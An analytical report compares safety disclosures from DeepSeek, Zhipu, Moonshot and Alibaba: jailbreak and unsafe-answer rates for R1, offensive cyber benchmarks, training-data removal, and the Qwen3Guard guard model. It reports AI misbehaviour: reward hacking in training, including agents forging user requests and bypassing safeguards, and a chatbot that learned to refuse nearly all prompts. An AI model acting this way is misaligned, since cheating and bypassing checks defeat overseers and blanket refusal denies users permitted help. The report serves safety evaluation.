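R1's average is slightly higher than those of all three American models when the filter is on, but the lowest in the table when it is off. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model 'Jailbreak' Risks* (2025), a retelling of a South China Morning Post article, reported that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average on these benchmarks, which is true of R1 only when the filter is on.

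The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, the only benchmark for which DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 supplied the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, instead of refusing. If copyright explains most of the failures, a score of 35% is less alarming than it looks. But DeepSeek doesn't break the results down by type of question, so readers mostly can't check this explanation.

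Part of the problem was in R1's written reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored only the final answers, R1's unfiltered HarmBench result rose from 35% to 58%. A company that runs a chatbot can hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs the weights themselves can read all of it.

Four of the six sets of results come from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford University. DeepSeek produced the other two itself. For one of these, HarmBench, it replaced the small model that normally grades the answers because that model's judgements were unreliable. DeepSeek also counted automatic refusals by any company's filter as safe, which favours companies with strict filters.

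### The in-house test of 1,120 questions

Public test sets differ in size, language and scoring, so DeepSeek built its own. It divided what it calls "content safety challenges" into four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harm to people, and ethics. These have 28 subcategories, including religious stereotypes, organ trafficking and academic integrity. Staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese, 20 for each subcategory, and DeepSeek translated them into English, for a total of 1,120.

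DeepSeek used a version of GPT-4o to sort every answer into one of three classes. An unsafe answer breaks DeepSeek's ethical and safety standards. A safe answer responds to the question while pointing out the risk. A rejection is a flat refusal by either the model or the filter. The unsafe rate is the share of all answers classed as unsafe, and the rejection rate is the share classed as rejections. DeepSeek compared a sample of GPT-4o's labels with human judgements and found more than 95% agreement.

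DeepSeek prefers lower numbers on both measures because a safe answer, unlike a refusal, can warn the user. It then repeated the test with questions that included jailbreak prompts chosen at random from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Unsafe (%) | Rejected (%) | Unsafe under jailbreak (%) | Rejected under jailbreak (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
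| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |

On ordinary questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from about 282 to about 95 by refusing more often. The share of safe answers, calculated by subtracting the unsafe and refusal rates from 100%, fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so the filter also blocked some safe answers. Claude gave safe answers 85.7% of the time, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it balanced safety and usefulness well. OpenAI's o1 also had a low unsafe rate, but it refused half of the questions.

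The most worrying results in the report are for jailbreaks, where R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek describes R1 as comparable to GPT-4o, which is reasonable for ordinary questions, where R1's unsafe rate is 25.2% and GPT-4o's is 22.0%, but not for jailbreaks.

DeepSeek argues that open models are more exposed because people who run them locally have no filter. Its own figures only partly support this. Qwen2.5 also has open weights, yet its unsafe rate under jailbreak was slightly below GPT-4o's. R1 looks like an outlier, and its reasoning training may be part of the reason, since V3 shares its base model and did much better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

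DeepSeek states that the results for other companies' models include any external filters those companies use, so the like-for-like comparison for Claude or GPT-4o is R1 with its filter. For a business choosing between Claude's API and a downloaded copy of R1, however, the relevant results are those for R1 without its filter.

DeepSeek's commentary also describes R1 more favourably than the results justify when it concludes that the model does "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour. R1's unsafe rate in that category was 6.6% with the filter, about half of Claude's 14.1%, but 28.9% without it, the highest of any model in the comparison.

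To broaden the test, DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 languages, using only a sample of them for the less common languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, which favors filters because refusals score almost as well as safe answers. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, while Claude scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 75.2%. R1 scored at least 60% in every language, even without the filter.

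The report is informative, but outside scientists could not repeat the in-house test exactly because the questions are internal. Each subcategory has only 20 distinct questions, so scores for a single topic would be unreliable. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all of it was static. DeepSeek prepared its jailbreak prompts in advance, whereas real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. The filtered service's unsafe rate of 4.3% may therefore understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

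### What people get when they download R1

The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers and is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without adding protection is using the model in the "R1 alone" row.

DeepSeek says as much and advises developers to build a similar system, with standards adapted to their own needs. The paper includes the review instructions, which developers can copy, but not the keyword list. The reviewer, V3, has 671 billion parameters, so a small firm would probably have to pay for access to it or use a weaker reviewer, which might not match DeepSeek's results. Someone who wants harmful answers would leave the filter out.

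Much less is known about the safety of the other models in the R1 family, which the safety tables do not include. DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Some are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these six, so they never received R1's safety rewards directly, although they may have picked up some of R1's behavior from its outputs. The tables also omit R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting.

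### V3.2, V4 and the autumn 2026 models

Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, said the R1 supplement gave more "granular" detail about DeepSeek's testing, tech360.tv reported. He thought the recognition from peer review might encourage other Chinese companies that wanted to publish in leading journals to be more open. That incentive is weaker for technical reports that companies post online without peer review.

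The main contributions of *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the report on a later model, are a way to process long texts with less computation, a larger reinforcement learning programme and a system for generating practice tasks for agents. All three are meant to make the model more capable or more efficient.

The evaluation chapters of *DeepSeek V4*, the report on the April 2026 model, cover standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents. None of their headings concerns safety, and they have no section comparing V4's unsafe rate with R1's. The report has a section on sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which agents practise, but it is part of the account of how DeepSeek trained the model.

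DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026. The Beijing group Fangcun AI tested how it behaves as an agent through the public API, without special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

### Agents that cheat during training

DeepSeek has published more about reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what its developers wanted. This is an alignment problem, and it also wastes training, so developers have commercial reasons to work on it.

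The R1 paper describes a simple case of a model learning to get high grades rather than to give better answers. DeepSeek used a reward model to grade how helpful R1's answers were. As training went on, the grades kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems from the Codeforces website fell.

DeepSeek took two precautions. For mathematics, coding and logic, it used fixed rules instead of reward models, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program against test cases. Where it needed a reward model, it kept that part of the training short, so the grades for helpfulness and safety counted only in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek admitted that it had no good solution for tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer.

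Fixed rules for checking answers work less well once a model becomes an agent that can open files and use tools, because the agent may find the right answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an outside comparison, found exploits in 0.6% of cases for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The gap is strong evidence of a link with reinforcement learning, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because the two models differ in all their training after the base model.

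According to *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, which retells a Reuters investigation, DeepSeek disclosed in September 2026 that agents in its own production training had tried to get answers through unintended channels, and that some had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards. DeepSeek responded by tightening access controls.

The disclosure about reward hacking very probably comes from *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train agents at scale. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) attributed the finding to the latest paper by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered the company's methods for reducing reward hacking.

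This evidence is useful because it concerns real training runs, which outsiders cannot observe. It resembles OpenAI's work on agents that exceed their permissions, although OpenAI published rates for successive models. Access controls can stop an agent from reaching an answer it should not see, but they do not remove its tendency to look for one, and the agent may later work somewhere with weaker controls.

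### Which frontier risks are missing?

The R1 safety report contains no dangerous-capability evaluation. Some of its questions touch on terrorism, drug manufacture and cybercrime, but they measure only whether the model gives an unsafe answer, not how much that answer would help someone cause harm. Useless instructions would raise the unsafe rate as much as instructions that saved an attacker months of work.

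DeepSeek has warned that R1's reasoning makes dangerous plans more practical. A test could measure that effect by comparing what people achieve with and without the model, or by having experts grade its plans, but DeepSeek published neither kind of test for R1.

The report also leaves out several other risks that the American companies test for:

- help with developing or producing biological and chemical weapons
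- finding and exploiting security flaws without human guidance
- speeding up AI research
- deceiving developers or sabotaging their work, beyond the cheating that DeepSeek found in training

DeepSeek may have tested for some of these risks in private. tech360.tv reported in September 2025 that the company had previously evaluated its models for "frontier risks". The article did not name the risks or the models, and it gave no results. It is some evidence that DeepSeek does not ignore severe risks, but it does not show how thorough the testing was or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

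## What do the Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax reports say about safety?

Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot launched new flagship models in the second half of 2026, and all three addressed the risk that people would use them for hacking. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba filtered the training data of Qwen4-Max and did not release the model's weights.

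The comparison below covers these launches and draws on model cards, company posts and press coverage. It leaves out the companies' longer technical reports, such as the 2025 reports on Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, so a test missing from a launch document may still appear elsewhere. It also leaves out MiniMax, so readers can't use it to judge that company's safety work.

### The hacking scores of GLM-5.3

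Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every improvement to post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

The *GLM-5.3* model card has no safety section. It contains a short introduction, a table of 16 benchmarks, advice on running the model and notes on the test settings. None of the benchmarks measures how often the model refuses a harmful request, whether it could help with a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users.

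Three of them measure hacking ability. Zhipu presents the results as a strength of the model, but they are also the closest thing in the card to a dangerous-capability evaluation. The tests cover vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and exploits, which are working methods of using them.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | ExploitGym (tasks solved in 2 hours / 6 hours) | ExploitBench (%) |
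| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 105 / 130 | 54.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 29 / 39 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 36 / 70 | 32.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 181 / 247 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 216 / 293 | 76.5 |

CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in source code by making the program fail. GLM-5.3 has the highest score, and several news reports led with its win over Anthropic. But it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 by only about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Zhipu ran each task only once, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

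A crash alone is also weak evidence of a serious new flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the launch, notes that the original CyberGym paper reported 759 raw crashes, and that people who checked them confirmed only nine as zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers).

The other two benchmarks are about exploits, and the American models are well ahead on both. Within six hours, GLM-5.3 solved about 15% of ExploitGym's 869 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 34%.

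These hours are nominal, however, because Zhipu adjusted them for the speed at which each model produces text. GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens (pieces of words) per second and Kimi K3 produces 40, so GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much in the same nominal period. The adjustment makes sense for estimating what an attacker can do in an afternoon, but it exaggerates the difference in skill. It is fairer to compare skill using Kimi K3's six-hour result and GLM-5.3's two-hour result, since the two models could write roughly the same amount in those periods. GLM-5.3 still wins that comparison, by 105 tasks to 70.

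GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench includes partial credit, so it does not mean that the model completed 54.4% of the attacks. The score for each of the 41 tasks is the share of possible capabilities that the model demonstrates. Zhipu ran three revisions and credited a model with every capability it showed in any of them. A model that showed two of a task's five capabilities in the first revision and a third in the second would score 60% on that task, even though it never showed all three together.

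It is also unclear which Anthropic model Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 with. The card names Fable 5, but ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes the same CyberGym score to Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. The difference matters because anyone can download GLM-5.3, while its nearest rival may be restricted to vetted users.

Zhipu describes its test settings in more detail than most launch documents do. For the cyber benchmarks, it lists the software that ran the model, the limits on output and the number of attempts. It also removed records of past code changes and blocked most websites so that the model could not look up the answers.

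The card comes closest to discussing alignment in these precautions against cheating. In the coding benchmark NL2Repo, Zhipu used fixed rules and a language model to block what it calls malicious behaviours, such as downloading software without permission. In two other benchmarks, it removed automatic checks that had rejected honest solutions and used a language model to inspect the work instead. Zhipu does not report how often GLM-5.3 tried to cheat.

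Reward hacking was also a concern in training, because a grader that passed unfinished work would have taught the model that such work earns a reward. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, Zhipu needed more practice tasks than its staff could build, so it had AI agents create some of them. A separate agent graded the model's work. Zhipu built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and accepted its verdicts only if it passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.

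### Why Zhipu held back the weights

On launch day, Zhipu offered GLM-5.3 through its coding subscriptions and its API but not for download. It promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after further safety evaluation and "hardening" (strengthening the protections). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Zhipu delayed the weights because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Zhipu also set up a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

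It is less clear whether Zhipu meant to build a model with these abilities. In the card, Zhipu calls them "emergent" and says they developed faster than it expected. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* similarly reports that Zhipu did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

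*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers a plausible way to reconcile these accounts. Zhipu deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and this unintentionally made it much better at exploiting them. If so, "emergent" accurately describes the model's skill at exploiting flaws, but not all of its hacking ability. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should probably expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them.

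Zhipu also tried its models on real software, working with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. After experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, Zhipu counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects.

The testers used GLM-5.3 to look for faults in other people's programs, not in the model itself, although ChinaTechNews calls this work "red-teaming". The work is good evidence of what the model can do and may have helped the projects concerned, but it does not show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal.

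Accounts differ on how serious the flaws are. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high severity. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) both give the number as 1,097 and the severity as medium to high. The milder description is probably correct, because two reports give it alongside an exact count.

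Zhipu set up a public ledger to track the flaws. At launch, it had disclosed 53 and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the affected projects, so outsiders could check only about 2% of the total. There is also a risk that someone with the weights might rediscover a flaw before the affected project fixes it.

### What happened after the delay

Zhipu announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, two weeks after the model's launch. The company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

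The model card contains no results from those two weeks, so readers cannot tell what Zhipu tested, what it found or whether it changed the model before releasing the weights. Zhipu had also announced an approximate release date rather than a condition that the model had to meet. The delay shows that a safety concern can affect when Zhipu releases a model, but it is weaker evidence that a bad result could have stopped a release.

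GLM-5.3 also has a new licence. GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The new one requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a model service. IlSoftware.it reports that Zhipu itself carries out the review. The rule affects a handful of very large companies, which are easy to find and have reputations to protect, but not a small group of hackers who download the model and run it themselves.

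Zhipu has acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public. It argues for releasing them anyway because defenders need good tools as much as attackers do. As a recent example, it could cite Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards kept American models from helping. Zhipu also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for bugs.

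OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view in a post on 17 August that linked to the GLM-5.3 launch. He warned that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He is not a neutral judge, because OpenAI sells a closed competitor, but OpenAI and Anthropic do require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Zhipu's temporary one.

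The same article reports that Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence while the larger model's weights were still to come. It gives no cyber scores for Flash and mentions no comparable delay. Smaller models are usually less capable, but a published score would be better evidence of Flash's cyber capability than its size.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, had "mixed" safeguards and security, which did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

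### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, its July 2026 flagship model, is 47 pages long. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes only commercial licence conditions. A company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to the model needs an agreement with Moonshot, and the largest products must display the name "Kimi K3". Zhipu's licence, by contrast, refers to security. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

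Moonshot AI introduced the next model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, a launch post rather than a technical report. The post opens with a chart of 14 evaluations in coding, science and knowledge work, and much of the rest describes what the model can build.

The post also has a section on cybersecurity, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers unusually frank for a model launch. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security-related content in the general data from the middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning.

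Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It compared the resulting model with a similar version that had received the full training, using an internal benchmark that Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* identifies as xdev-bench-hard.

The benchmark uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software. For example, an item might concern a flaw in Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers. The model would receive the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual defences on. It would have to make the program run code of the attacker's choice, not just crash it. The model solves an item if it succeeds in any of three attempts.

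The version with full training solved 90.5% of the items, and the released version solved 81.0%.

The two versions differ mainly in the material that Moonshot removed, so comparing them shows roughly what the removal achieved, which a single score would not. The removal had a limited effect. The share of unsolved items doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model kept about nine-tenths of its original success rate and remained better at these tasks than Kimi K3. An attacker who runs the weights can try more than three times, so the practical reduction may be even smaller.

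Training a model to refuse leaves the ability in place, so a user might still talk the model into using it. Removing the data avoids this if the model never learns the technique. But someone could teach it the technique with additional training, and the 81.0% result suggests that a model that is good at programming can use ordinary code to work out much of what was removed.

Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard despite its remaining hacking ability, because the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company adds that open models help organisations inspect their own systems, including old software that rarely gets a security review.

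This argument has some merit, because a weaker model adds less danger if attackers can already use a stronger one. But the comparison leaves out the protections around closed models, such as screening and registration, which a downloaded copy lacks. Two equally capable models may therefore pose quite different risks.

Moonshot's principle also permits more capable models as competitors improve theirs. Each time an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, the principle allows Moonshot to publish a more capable one a few months later, even if defenders have not caught up. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe what a model can help a person do, regardless of what other models are on the market.

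Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. To repeat the comparison, other researchers would need access to the company's internal benchmark and to the version with full training. Moonshot published its account 12 days before the weights, early enough to be useful. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are now on Hugging Face.

The post reports one other result somewhat relevant to safety, from an internal test of hallucinations, or confident false statements. The share of wrong claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot warns that it chose difficult questions, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. The test mainly measures reliability, though a false answer about medicine or the law can do harm.

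### What Alibaba announced with Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. According to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, Alibaba filtered parts of the training data to remove offensive cyber skills while keeping defensive ones. The company also prepared special datasets and added protections in post-training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

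The second protection sets Qwen4-Max apart from the other two launches, which concentrated on hacking, and overlaps with the weapons risks that Anthropic assesses. The coverage of the launch includes no score for either protection, though Alibaba did give exact figures for coding and cost. It claims 75.7 points on coding, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the cost of an average office task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

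Without a test, it is difficult to judge how well the filtering worked. Moonshot's own filtering reduced the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, which is a reason for caution. Alibaba wants Qwen4-Max to detect vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, but an intruder could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit.

Zhipu, a rival of Alibaba, had already published results for the previous Qwen flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in its GLM-5.3 card. Qwen3.8-Max scored 78.5% on CyberGym, close to the American models, but solved only 26 ExploitGym tasks within six hours, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3. These results suggest that Qwen3.8-Max was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. They do not transfer to Qwen4-Max, which has a new architecture.

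Alibaba runs Qwen4-Max only on its own services, so it keeps a safeguard that Zhipu and Moonshot gave up when they published their weights. It may have kept the model closed for commercial reasons, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* does not connect the decision with safety. The newspaper does link the upgraded security measures to recent incidents that raised concern about open-weight models, and notes that Tencent and Moonshot made similar moves.

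Alibaba will give up this safeguard for the smaller Qwen4 models, whose weights it plans to release.

### The checklist side by side

The table covers the eight questions for the three launches, DeepSeek's R1 safety report and Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5. It includes the R1 report, which is older than the others, because DeepSeek's evaluation chapters for V4 have no safety heading.

| Question | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen4-Max | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
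| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space for safety | No safety section in the model card | One section of a launch post | Brief account of safeguards | About 11 of 83 pages in the supplement | Several chapters |
| Risks tested | Hacking ability | Hacking ability | No safety test reported | Content safety | Content safety, frontier risk and alignment |
| Repeatable? | Largely: named benchmarks and detailed settings | No: internal benchmark | Nothing to repeat | Public benchmarks only | Some tests |
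| Numbers | Three cyber benchmarks | 81.0%, against 90.5% without data removal | None for safety | Yes, with and without the filter | Yes |
| Rivals | Six models from other companies | Closed models | None for safety | Four models | Mostly earlier Claude models |
| Outside testers | Universities and security firms, which used the model to find flaws | None reported | None reported | Stanford's HELM supplied four of six benchmark results | METR and Frontier Design |
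| Effect on release | Weights delayed by two weeks | Hacking material removed from training | Training data filtered | None: tests came later | Safeguards tied to existing thresholds |
| Timing | Scores two weeks before the weights | 12 days before the weights | With the launch | Months after the model | With the launch |

Some of these differences are in how much the companies test and publish. Anthropic covers more risks than any of the Chinese launches and gives more results for each. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba could narrow this gap by testing more and publishing what they find. Some differences favour the Chinese companies. Zhipu compares its cyber scores with those of six models from other companies, whereas Anthropic's headline safety comparisons are with its own models. Moonshot measured the effect of a safeguard by testing the model with and without it, as DeepSeek had done with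 its filter.

The cards also differ in purpose. Anthropic's card is meant to help readers decide whether a model is safe enough to use, so it presents a high score on a hacking test as a warning, while Zhipu's presents such a score as an achievement. Zhipu clearly understood the danger, since it delayed releasing the weights, but its card mentions neither the delay nor the reason for it.

The companies also make decisions in different ways. Anthropic defines dangerous levels of capability, and the safeguards for those levels, before it tests a model. Zhipu responded to a result it had not expected, and Moonshot compared its model with those its competitors had already released. Readers can check Anthropic's decision against a written rule, but for GLM-5.3 they could check only whether Zhipu released the weights after two weeks.

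The reports also differ in kind on alignment. Anthropic tests it for its own sake, whereas Zhipu guarded against cheating to keep its benchmark scores valid, and DeepSeek worked on the same problem because cheating spoils training. Zhipu and DeepSeek had to watch for misbehaviour to do this, so they probably have some of the evidence that a chapter on alignment would need.

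## How much separate safety research do the Chinese companies publish?

Alibaba has published at least three standalone safety papers since September 2025, all mainly about content safety. The Future of Life Institute, which looked only for research relevant to extreme risks, counted four papers from Alibaba and none from Zhipu from 2023 to May 2026, compared with 114 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. It did not assess Moonshot or MiniMax.

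### Alibaba's report on its own safety practice

In April 2025, Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) published a chapter on safety and governance in a seven-part report on language models. CESI is a standards body under the industry ministry. AI Safety in China summarises the chapter but does not say which Alibaba unit wrote it.

The chapter covers a model from training to everyday use. Alibaba trains its models on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, with data adapted to Chinese regulations and culture. Data labelers follow detailed rulebooks, and the company logs their work so it can trace a label later.

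Alibaba uses two tools to red-team models before release. Moyu simulates a real deployment in which testers can attack and defend a model. RedChain generates attacks automatically, including ones that use several languages, combine text with other media or span several turns of a conversation.

Alibaba first checks a library of approved answers to common questions. If the library has no answer, the company screens both the user's question and the model's output for harmful or non-compliant content. It built its input filter on Prompt Guard, an open tool from Meta, and claims to have reduced false alarms. It also uses Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic.

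AI Safety in China considered this a rare degree of openness for a major Chinese developer. It also found that Alibaba's practices were mostly meant to comply with Chinese rules, and that the chapter did not discuss catastrophic risks. The answer library, for example, gives a company close control over what a chatbot tells users about a sensitive subject, but does little about a model that can break into computer systems.

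### How the Qwen team trained a guard model

The Qwen team's own *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models, which read a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer and classify it as safe or unsafe. The models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, so they need far less computing power than the 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek uses to review R1's answers. Anyone can download them under a permissive licence.

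The guard sorts harmful material into nine categories:

- violence, including how to make or use weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking or drug production
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, from discrimination to insults
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violations
- jailbreaks, a category that applies only to prompts

Biological and chemical weapons have no separate category. The team defines the political category more narrowly than its name suggests, as deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, but the definition doesn't specify who decides what is false.

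The team built a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. It did so in four steps:

1. **Prompts.** Language models wrote prompts around keywords for each category, such as "TNT" for explosives. The team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same shape, for instance a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Otherwise the guard might have learned that the word "make" is dangerous.
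2. **Answers.** Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used a base model without it. It also collected written reasoning from several models, including DeepSeek-R1.
3. **Labels.** Several Qwen models labelled the examples and voted on the result. The team checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled, and the two agreed closely.
4. **Borderline cases.** The team split the data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. The guards then labelled the half they had not seen. Where they disagreed, the team marked the example as "controversial".

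The paper contradicts itself on the last step. It first explains that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, then describes the guard that received them as the strict one. The method works either way, since it needs only two guards that differ in strictness.

Each operator can decide whether the guard treats material labeled "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Strict mode might suit a homework app for children, and loose mode a website for crime fiction.

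Qwen models did much of the labelling and translating, which is a weakness of this approach. If they all miss the same kind of problem, the guard will probably miss it too.

### How it checks an answer while the model is writing

Most guard models check an answer only after it is complete. By then a user watching the text appear may have read the harmful part, so the Qwen team made a second version of its guard model that checks each token as the chatbot produces it.

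To train this version, the team needed to know where each harmful answer became harmful, but it had labels only for whole answers. It cut each answer off after every token and used several language models to complete it. If at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial, the team flagged the token. A larger Qwen model then had to confirm the flag using only the text up to that token. This second check was needed because a language model can turn a harmless opening into something harmful on its own. The team labelled the first token flagged by both checks, and everything after it, as harmful.

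In use, the guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms. In about 86% of 813 answers without written reasoning, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. It did less well on 569 examples that included reasoning, catching the problem within 128 tokens, or about a short paragraph, roughly two-thirds of the time. The team had removed examples on which the annotators disagreed, so both figures describe the clearer cases.

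The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the cost in accuracy at about two points compared with the version that reads whole answers.

### Do the scores hold up?

The team compared Qwen3Guard with seven other guard models using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags. A perfect guard scores 100.

| Test | Qwen3Guard (8B, whole answers) | Best rival |
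| --- | --- | --- |
| English prompts | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 63.0 |
| Prompts in many languages | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Answers in many languages | 77.6 | 74.0 |

These averages favor Qwen3Guard in two ways. First, the team used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, while the rivals had a single setting. On English prompts, the 8B model averages 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, both slightly below the best rival's 87.0. The team can reasonably reply that a real operator would choose the mode that suits its policy. On English answers, Qwen3Guard outscores its rivals even in strict mode alone.

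Second, the Chinese averages include the Qwen team's own test on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on that test's prompts and the best rival scored 48.3, which is unsurprising because the team wrote both the definition and the test. Without this test, Qwen3Guard is still the best of the group in Chinese, but its lead shrinks from 16.7 points to 4.9 on prompts and from 24.1 to 9.9 on answers.

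The team also used the guard to train a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. When the training rewarded only safe answers, the chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. With written reasoning switched off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

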